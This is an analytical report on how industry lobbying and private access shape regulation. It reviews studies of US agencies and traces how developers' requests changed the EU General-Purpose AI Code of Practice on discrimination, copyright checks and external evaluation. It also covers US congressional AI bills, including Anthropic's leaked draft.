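Companies that had met with the Federal Reserve gained tens of billions of dollars more than expected in the minutes and hours after proposals came out. But companies with more money and legal expertise lobby more, and they might have done well anyway. Libgober therefore compared the companies that had met with the Federal Reserve with their most similar direct competitors that had not. The advantage shrank but did not disappear. In a similar test of comments, companies that had commented did better than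 expected after final rules came out, but their closest competitors did almost exactly as well.

This is the most direct evidence that meetings are worth more than comments, but Libgober tested meetings when the Federal Reserve announced a proposal and comments when it announced the final rule. Investors had already seen the proposal by then, so the final rule should have surprised them less. Commenters may also win benefits that their competitors share. If one AI developer uses a comment to persuade an agency to give every developer another year to comply, all of their shares should rise together, and a comparison between them would show no effect.

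Written comments seem to have some value. Libgober found that the Federal Reserve often made concessions that commenters had asked for, and that these were associated with higher share prices. *Lobbying with Lawyers*, a related study of Federal Reserve rules, estimates the excess gains of participating banks at $7 billion.

Libgober thinks meetings work better than comments because they let a company speak directly to senior officials before a proposal, while those officials still have many options open. Comments arrive when the agency has less freedom to change the proposal, and they are less likely to reach the people in charge. He calls the idea that companies gained because they had met officials "more speculative, although plausible". A company that would profit most from a particular definition has the strongest reason to ask for a meeting, and its shares would jump even if the Federal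 Reserve had chosen that definition for its own reasons. A higher share price also doesn't mean that the public lost.

### Lobbying the White House reviewers

Unlike most agencies, OIRA gives researchers both a log of its meetings and drafts of rules from before its review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) covers 1,526 rules that OIRA reviewed in their final form between January 2005 and June 2011. The agencies had already responded to public comments by then, which makes it easier to separate the effects of meetings from those of comments. Outsiders lobbied OIRA on 126 of the rules.

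In one case, the pharmaceutical industry used a lobbying document to ask OIRA to delay a rule's effective date for a common asthma drug, and the final rule delayed it by a year. Groups other than businesses also won changes. The union for judges who hear Social Security cases met OIRA about a rule that limited their discretion, and the final version dropped a minimum number of cases per year and turned a compulsory scheduling programme into a three-year trial.

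Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism software to measure how much of each rule's text changed between the draft OIRA received and the rule the agency published. Among rules that drew lobbying, the median change was 11%, and the largest was 86%.

Lobbyists choose which rules to target, so Haeder and Yackee corrected for this in two steps. They first predicted which rules would attract lobbying, from features such as economic importance, legal deadlines and the length of OIRA's review. Then, looking only at the lobbied rules, they adjusted for unmeasured features that might both draw lobbyists and lead to changes. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, or about 12 points for 20 groups, and each additional professional lobbying firm with about 2 points more.

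The correction accounts for whether a rule attracted any lobbying, but not for how much. Suppose an AI testing rule is so badly drafted that twenty groups complain to OIRA, whose own economists also dislike it. The rule will change a great deal, and lobbying will appear to be the cause even if the economists would have insisted on every change.

In Haeder and Yackee's best-known finding, each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change to a rule. They found no statistically significant effect for meetings attended only by public-interest groups. They concluded that industry lobbying influences rules when nobody opposes it, but that unopposed lobbying by public-interest groups does not appear to.

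The estimates don't support so sharp a contrast. The estimate for public-interest groups was 5 points per meeting, more than twice the industry estimate, but its standard error implies a 95% range from about −1 to 11 points, compared with 0.5 to 4 points for industry. Public-interest groups could therefore have had less influence than industry, or considerably more. Haeder and Yackee also compared rules on which only one type of group had lobbied with rules on which both had, and found no clear difference.

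The evidence better supports the finding that business lobbies unopposed much more often than public-interest groups do. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking*, Haeder and Yackee report that public-interest groups lobbied OIRA without opposition in only a handful of cases. Industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of attendance across nearly 800 meetings. OIRA generally meets anyone who asks, so refusals do not explain the gap. Many groups may lack the staff or specialist knowledge to make use of a meeting.

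The software also treats all changes alike. A rule that became 15% different could have become stricter, weaker or just clearer, and Haeder and Yackee left the direction of change to future research.

### Lobbyists who used to be officials

A company that wants private access could hire someone who already has it. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas examined whether hiring former officials makes lobbying more successful. They followed 50 interest groups from 2000 to 2016 and collected 1,849 of their comments on proposed federal rules. The groups used 749 lobbyists, 418 of whom had worked for the federal government, usually in Congress or the White House.

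Dwidar and Thomas measured success by how much of a comment's wording appeared in the final rule. Groups that relied more on former officials did no better, even when those officials came from federal agencies. But only 49 of the lobbyists were former agency staff, so the study could have missed a large advantage.

The bigger problem is that Dwidar and Thomas looked for the advantage in written comments. They suggest that a former official may be most useful earlier, because she knows that a rule is coming and which former colleague is drafting it. Their result is good evidence that hiring former officials doesn't generally make comments more successful, but it doesn't show whether those officials can reach agency staff privately.

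Movement from industry into government may matter more than the reverse. Dwidar and Thomas describe studies from the 1970s and 1980s which found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in broadcasting sided with the industry more often. Because those commissioners made the decisions themselves, they could favor the industry without a private meeting.

### How much of this is selection?

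If groups seek meetings about rules that are likely to change anyway, researchers will overestimate the effect of meetings. But, as with letter campaigns, groups may also lobby hardest when they expect to lose, which would make helpful meetings look useless. Because selection can bias the estimates in either direction, researchers can't safely correct for it by lowering every estimate.

Selection could account for all of the gap in Yackee's transport study, and the OIRA study doesn't reliably rule it out either. Libgober's result is harder to explain away because he compared similar companies' reactions to the same announcement, but he could match companies only on features he could observe.

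Insiders' accounts make it hard to believe that meetings have no effect. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said that without early help from industry, the agency would write "ridiculous" rules because it did not fully understand what it was regulating. If that is true, private contact changes rules substantially, and some of the changes improve them. Early meetings therefore probably influence rules in ways that later comments can't, but none of these studies reliably estimates how much. A better test would compare rules for which meetings fell through for some unrelated reason, such as an official's illness, with rules for which the meetings went ahead.

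### From trucks and banks to AI

All of these studies concern US agency regulations, but drafters of AI rules often write codes, standards or statutes. The three industries also differ from AI in ways that affect how much a private conversation might matter.

In transport, the people who thought their private contacts had the most influence worked for other parts of government. State transport departments run roads and employ engineers, so federal officials could check a manufacturer's claims with someone who had practical experience and no product to sell. Few public bodies train advanced AI models, so officials drafting AI rules have fewer such people to consult.

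Air pollution rules are the closest match to AI rules in what regulators need to learn from companies. Congress told the EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, so officials had to find out from companies what the best equipment could do. A rule based on the leading AI developers' own safety tests would create the same need. But the EPA could often compare many plants, and it sent out formal requests for information. An AI agency might have only a handful of developers to compare, and if it couldn't demand their test results, it would depend on whatever they chose to share. Private contact could then influence the rules more than it did at the EPA.

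Like AI, finance has wealthy companies and complex products. But Libgober's method would be hard to repeat for AI, because it requires many similar companies with listed shares, and an AI rule might barely move the share price of a company that earns most of its money from something else.

The size of any effect in these industries therefore can't be assumed to be the same in AI. Unequal access is more likely to recur, since it appeared at the EPA, the financial regulators and OIRA. Publicity may not correct it. The Volcker Rule attracted about 8,000 public letters before the agencies proposed it, most of them copies of a form letter demanding a strong rule, but the financial industry still had about 93% of the meetings.

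## Did developers' access weaken the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

Researchers who study private lobbying of US agencies rarely know what a rule looked like before the lobbying began, but the EU's Code of Practice left a fuller record. Its drafters published three drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes, and some of the developers' requests have become public. The drafters held developer workshops that other participants could not attend. Over nine months of drafting, developers got most of what they wanted on discrimination and copyright checks and much less on outside evaluation of their models. The record doesn't show whether the workshops affected these outcomes.

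### What the Code does and who wrote it

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document those models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for these extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

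The Act sets out these duties in a few sentences. For example, it requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not list the risks they must test for. The Code supplies that detail. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards. Developers can refuse to sign it, but they must then show another way that they meet the Act's duties.

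The Commission's AI Office organised the work and gave legal advice, and thirteen outside experts wrote the text. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk.

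According to a timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), 1,000 participants attended the opening event on September 30, 2024. The experts published drafts in November and December, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. Participants could comment in writing on each draft, and the first received 354 submissions.

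### Who could talk to the drafters

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation of how the code was drafted. They relied partly on anonymous insiders, but some sources spoke on the record, and the code's second draft confirms that the chairs led separate workshops for developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. A reported invitation list for the developer workshops included 15 US companies, almost half of those listed, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The French developer Mistral was also on the list.

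The other 350 or so organisations attended working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. The European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find allies.

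Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the developer workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Without minutes, if a developer told the chairs that an outside evaluation would take six months, a researcher who knew it could take six weeks could not have known to correct the claim. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

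Access may have become more unequal towards the end of the drafting. The June 2025 opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that a few leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. It gives no source, though Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year. Taylor Wessing's timeline also lists a workshop for developers in early July, just before the closing event for all participants.

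In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, since the workshops' invitation list included only about thirty companies. Developers would have lost most of the arguments if the chairs had simply counted comments for and against each clause. But being outnumbered in a plenary matters less to a company that can also talk to the chairs without its critics present. Large companies could also spread the work among many policy staff, while some civil society groups had one or two people following the entire process.

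The Commission rejected the investigators' findings. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the workshops. A better defence is that developers have to carry out the Code and know things that the chairs needed to learn. The Act lets the AI Office invite all developers of general-purpose models to help draw up codes, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act did not require the office to include civil society at all. He suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise.

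### The consultants

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to an earlier news report, none of Wavestone's clients developed general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Wavestone was helping to introduce Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Even if Microsoft was not strictly a client, Wavestone had a reason to want Microsoft's products to sell. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All the largest technology companies were members of CEPS, which charges members €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

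Insiders said the consultants mostly prepared meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. These summaries can matter because a chair who receives hundreds of submissions in a few weeks may read one line instead of a group's twenty pages. The investigators did not report any slanted summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

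In May 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. Kroet notes in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Ombudsman had already warned the Commission about such contracts in a 2020 case. A ruling against the Commission would show that it chose its contractors badly. Somebody would still have to compare the contractors' summaries with the original comments to show that the contractors weakened the Code.

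### Three provisions in four texts

The clearest evidence of what developers wanted comes from Germany, where lobbyists file position papers in a public register. Microsoft sent the economy ministry papers on the second draft in February 2025 and on the third in April (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Google sent the ministry a 102-page document on January 15, the day comments on the second draft were due (Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). It followed this in February with a one-page paper for members of the German parliament.

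None of these papers was addressed to the chairs. But the chairs met representatives of the member states, whose approval the Code needed, so a request to a German ministry could reach the chairs indirectly. The papers show what the two companies wanted and when, but not what the companies said in the workshops.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
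|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed as a systemic risk | On the list that every signatory must assess | Moved to a list of risks for possible consideration | Off the mandatory list, but still among the risks to consider |
| Copyright checks on data from third parties | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Seek assurances, judge whether they are plausible, and take samples if they fall short | Try to find out whether the data collectors obeyed websites' opt-outs | No separate commitment |
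| External evaluation before release | Proposed, with little detail on who qualifies | Required in specified cases, unless the developer can find no qualified evaluator | Still required, with exceptions | Still required, with exceptions |

The three provisions fare differently under Carpenter's test for capture, which asks whether an industry deliberately moved a rule away from the public interest.

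### Discrimination

The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. The second draft kept it on the mandatory list, with a warning that a model could pass illegal bias on to many products. For example, if 500 banks built loan software on one model that underrated applicants from an ethnic minority, testing the model once could reveal a problem that each bank might otherwise miss.

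Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical words. The third draft made the change, requiring developers to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers would decide what was foreseeable.

The final Code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists discrimination as one of the risks a developer should consider when looking for others. A developer that ignores discrimination would therefore breach the Code, but one that considers it and decides it is not a systemic risk may not have to do anything more.

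After the developers made their request, the text clearly moved towards it. Whether the change went against the public interest is less clear. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by a digital rights group, points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights and that its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention harmful bias and discrimination. But the definition also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple hiring program can discriminate as badly as an advanced model, so a lawyer with no ties to the industry might have advised the same change.

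This is a plausible but unproven case of capture. The drafters also refused a very similar request from Microsoft. In April, Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that harmful manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities either, and asked the drafters to take it off the mandatory list.

### Copyright checks on third-party data

Developers often buy or download collections of data assembled by others. COMMUNIA (2024), an association that promotes access to culture and knowledge, quotes the first draft's call for "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a developer signs a contract for such data. In the second draft, this meant that a developer buying ten million news articles would ask the seller whether it had the rights to them, and would check a random sample if the answer wasn't believable. The draft stated that nobody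 had to check every article.

In February, Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* asked the drafters to delete this measure and the next one, on lawful access to copyrighted works. It said the measures would reverse the burden of proof by making developers show they had complied. Google's *AI Act Code of Practice*, the paper for German legislators, complained that unclear checks on datasets created a considerable liability risk.

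Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains that the third draft weakened the commitment, so that developers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data came from web crawlers that obey the Robot Exclusion Protocol, a standard file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website. The final Code has no commitment of this kind. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* notes that the Code's copyright section lacks safeguards against misuse of third-party data.

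Of the three provisions, the one on copyright came closest to what developers had requested. Developers also seem to have pushed hardest on it. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

Developers did not get everything they wanted. Microsoft also wanted the measure on lawful access deleted, but the final Code keeps a narrower version for web crawling. Corporate Europe Observatory also overstates one defeat for authors. It says the third draft replaced a prohibition on infringing uses with "reasonable efforts" to prevent infringing output, but the second draft covered these in two separate measures. Under one, developers would forbid infringing uses in their terms of service. Under the other, they would make "best efforts" to stop a model reproducing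 the works it was trained on. The final Code contains both a prohibition in the terms of service and a commitment to technical safeguards.

By Carpenter's test, there is good evidence that developers influenced the code but weaker evidence that this harmed the public. Copyright checks set developers' interests against those of publishers and authors, and it isn't obvious which are closer to the public's. The Act requires only that developers have a policy to comply with copyright law, and that law still applies to a purchased dataset whether or not the developer checked it. But authors are now less likely to discover an infringement. Nina George of the European Writers Council said that without a list of the titles used in training, authors can't file complaints or see whether developers respect their opt-outs.

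### External evaluation

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to overlook bad results, so the first draft proposed that outside experts assess models too. In the second draft, the chairs reported developers' objections that there were still few qualified evaluators, that outside assessments might be unnecessary and onerous, and that they could turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory.

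The chairs wrote that they had revised the measure to address these concerns. The second draft defined when a developer needed an outside assessment. It let a developer rely on internal tests if it searched in good faith for a qualified evaluator and found none, and it left developers free to reject evaluators' recommendations. The draft also promised evaluators enough time and access to the model, and protection from retaliation. It suggested that after a model's release, evaluators should get access within 30 days of asking and be able to publish their findings after 60 days' notice.

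This explanation is the strongest evidence in the case that developers changed the text, because the drafters cited developers' objections as a reason for the change. The drafters referred to developers in general and did not specify whether the objections came in a workshop or in writing.

Developers then asked for much more and mostly failed to get it. In February, Microsoft opposed giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, and in April it asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. In a February paper, Google attacked compulsory outside assessments "at every development step", greatly overstating how strict the second draft was. The final Code still requires independent evaluators before release, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

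These exceptions probably did not harm the public. Suppose only three teams in the world can properly test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and developers plan to release twelve models in a year. If nine are minor updates, the teams will do more good by studying the three new ones closely. The risk is that a developer will call a significantly different model a minor update. Still, external evaluation is a poor example of capture, because developers failed to make it voluntary.

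### Other reasons the text might have softened

The chairs warned readers not to treat the second draft, from December, as settled. They had written it quickly, and said that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet worked on it. The draft is therefore an imperfect guide to what they would have written if no developer had contacted them.

The experts drafting the code also had to stay within the Act. In April 2025, an article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, argued that the third draft still went further than the Act's obligations, even though the chairs had already softened it. Companies were not alone in raising legal objections. COMMUNIA complained that another copyright measure in the first draft had no legal basis. But the Act did not change between December and March, and the same experts, with the AI Office's legal advice, had twice listed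 discrimination as a systemic risk before they moved it. Either someone persuaded them that their first reading of the Act was wrong, or they had another reason for the change.

Political pressure rose during the same months. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In late April, the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The letter came too late to affect the third draft but could have affected the final text. None of this explains the exceptions for external evaluation in the second draft, which the chairs published in December 2024, before the Trump administration took office.

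The Commission's turn towards deregulation is also partly connected to lobbying. Virkkunen made her promise a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces the Commission's late 2025 proposals to weaken EU digital laws, including the AI Act, to the industry's requests. If developers helped bring about the turn, they influenced the Code partly through it.

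The drafters also needed developers to sign the Code. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if developers refused to sign, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati reply that the Commission was in a stronger position than it made out, because it could have adopted the Code by law, perhaps in a stricter version, and made it the official measure of compliance for everyone. On this view, developers had leverage only because the Commission wanted their signatures so much.

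The largest concessions were on discrimination and copyright, where the arguments were mostly legal and political and outsiders could follow them, rather than on questions that only developers could answer, such as how long an outside evaluation takes. That pattern fits an explanation based on developers' signatures, politics or the limits of the Act better than one based on private information. The workshops may still have mattered, because a threat not to sign is easier to make in a closed meeting.

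Developers' lobbying therefore probably weakened the provisions on discrimination and third-party data. Their private access to the chairs may have contributed, but the companies also lobbied governments and submitted written comments. Nobody has published evidence that separates the effects of these three channels.

### Who signed

Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that by the end of July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Mistral had agreed to sign the code. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainties. The European Commission's August list of signatories (2025) also includes Microsoft, and shows that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

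xAI's choice is awkward for the idea that concessions buy signatures. It accepted the chapter that still required external evaluation and turned down the copyright chapter, where developers had won one of their clearest victories. Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, reports that xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Meta had announced in February that it would not sign and did not change its mind. Other companies might have refused a stricter text, but the drafters gave ground on copyright and still failed to win over two prominent developers.

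Industry groups preferred the final text to the drafts but were not satisfied. After the third draft, twelve European associations called the changes encouraging but insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom welcomed a simpler Code that kept closer to the Act, but its *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) still warned of difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy. According to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, praised better protection of trade secrets.

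### The energy exemption

A fourth provision attracted attention only after the Code was finished. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but the Code seems to excuse them from this in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The member then complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry and asked for a first meeting by March 20, 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

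Carpenter's first step is easier to apply to energy than to discrimination or copyright, because the Act contains a specific energy duty to compare the Code with. Developers also had a motive. In its February 2025 paper, Google objected to disclosing the energy consumption of the infrastructure it uses for training, saying this could cause commercial harm and security risks. But that objection is not evidence that Google obtained the exemption, which the chairs may have added for developers who rent computing power and can't find out how much electricity it uses.

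The Commission's answer has consequences beyond energy. If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole Code, a developer that wins a doubtful clause during drafting is likely to keep it, because few officials would reject an entire code over one exemption. That makes what developers say to the drafters more important, since there may be no later chance to correct a single clause. The EU has kept using such codes. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced in July 2026 that Google would sign a separate code on AI-generated content.

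### Developers as interpreters of the Code

Developers also have a large say in what the Code requires in practice. Each signatory with a systemic-risk model writes its own safety framework, sets the level at which it considers a risk unacceptable, and justifies that level to the AI Office. If two developers found that their models gave a novice the same amount of help with a dangerous virus, one could delay release while the other released its model with extra safeguards. The AI Office can question either decision, but it will rely heavily on evidence from the developer's own tests, much of which the public will never see.

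## How do developers reach the people who write US AI rules?

Anyone can send a US agency a written comment about AI, and thousands of people have. But the main US laws on AI safety have come from state legislatures, and Congress is now working on its own laws. Developers reach legislators through letters, phone calls, sponsored trips and ready-made bill text, mostly out of public view because Congress has no dockets. The clearest case of a developer changing a bill's wording is from California in 2024, though the governor then vetoed the bill. The best-known cases from 2026 show contact or a request, but not yet an effect on any bill.

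### What people send to agencies

To study the public channel, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI terms and collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at 10 agencies. They kept only dockets in which the government later published some response, such as guidance or a report. They then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with copies of form letters and some other files. They used a language model to find citations in the remaining 2,664 comments. When tested on 101 comments the researchers had marked by hand, the model found about 90% of the sentences that cited something, and about 82% of the sentences it picked did cite something.

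A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows how often other commenters cited sources, compared with businesses that wrote the same amount.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
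| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

Because of these figures, the study found little support for information capture through comments alone. But it estimates that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that writes twice as much as a university will cite about as many sources. Companies also comment through their trade associations, which cite more than three times as much law. The figures for businesses therefore leave out part of what industry submits.

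Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of the self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Officials who want to guard against one-sided evidence would do better to watch for these few organisations than to distrust every company.

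The method may miss some self-citation by businesses, because they mostly cite websites, and information about who wrote a source is less complete for websites than for research articles. If a developer linked to its own blog post, the software might not count it. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, so the figures don't support the statement in the study's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. However, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

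This evidence shows what people submitted but not what officials did with it. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. Karakanta and co-authors' *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026) also examines public submissions on AI to the US government. Tran and colleagues group it with studies that use software to identify who took part and what positions they took. Such studies can show how far developers and their critics disagree, but researchers would need a later rule to find out whose positions officials adopted.

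### A trip to Austin and a spending total

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a non-profit whose parent organisation lobbies for the technology industry, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

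Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would have required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and stopped states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The institute's parent organisation, which had lobbied to override state laws, praised the draft. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

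The timing is weak evidence that the trip changed the draft, though it looks suspicious. Four days is too little time to write 269 pages, so most of the text must have existed before the aides left for Austin. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. According to Shaw, the industry had lobbied for voluntary safety standards, but the draft made audits compulsory.

The trip could matter more for later versions of the bill, since committee lawyers help handle amendments. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is based on the draft. A researcher looking for influence could compare the June and July texts, but would also need to know what the companies asked for in Austin. For now, the trip is evidence that the companies had privileged access, but not that they influenced the bill.

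Lobbying totals show even less about the wording of rules. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. That is about $64,000 a day, but it pays for lobbying on every subject that concerns Meta. The total doesn't show which officials Meta's lobbyists met or which clauses they discussed. A company may also spend heavily because it is losing. Some of the most valuable access costs almost nothing, such as a chief executive's phone call to a governor.

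### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

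To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

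Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and mostly disliked the draft. The table follows the comparison in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Compared with the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | They certify themselves | Weaker, because FRONTIER has standards and licensing |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Department must win in court | Weaker |
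| State laws on advanced AI | Overrides them, with exceptions such as child safety | Mostly similar |
| State orders to suspend a model | Forbids them when the reason is catastrophic risk | Weaker, because FRONTIER has no such ban |
| Developers' security, containment failures and automated AI research | Has specific provisions | Stronger |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The ban on tying evaluators' pay to their results would not prevent this, because developers would still choose whom to hire. A developer could pass over an evaluator that takes six weeks and sometimes reports serious problems in favor of one that takes one week and has never reported any, even if both charge a fixed fee.

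Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the draft's instructions for judges. Under the draft, a court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Suppose blocking a model would cost $400 million, and leaving it available would create a 5% chance of $20 billion in damage, or $1 billion on average. A judge who weighed both would block the model. Under the draft, the judge would have to consider the danger when deciding whether it was imminent, but a 5% chance might not pass that test, and the only cost the judge would be instructed to weigh is the $400 million.

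The draft would also leave the Commerce Department unable to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, even if the technology changed. The draft would override many state laws too, and Hashim argues that only Congress could therefore make the rules stricter.

### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics. Cimino said that the company had been promoting a policy framework for months and that federal policymakers wanted to see what it would look like as a bill. Anthropic then shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that were already working on the subject. The thresholds for death and damage came from California law. Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the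 power to halt a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it.

That worry is reasonable coming from Anthropic. Even Hashim, who thinks the draft puts business interests first, describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a safeguard against abuse doesn't have to be slow. Cimino compared the proposal with emergency powers over workplace dangers, and Mowshowitz points out that officials can already get a temporary court order under workplace safety law without warning the employer. He wants the government to be able to stop a model immediately and argue about it in court afterwards.

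Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

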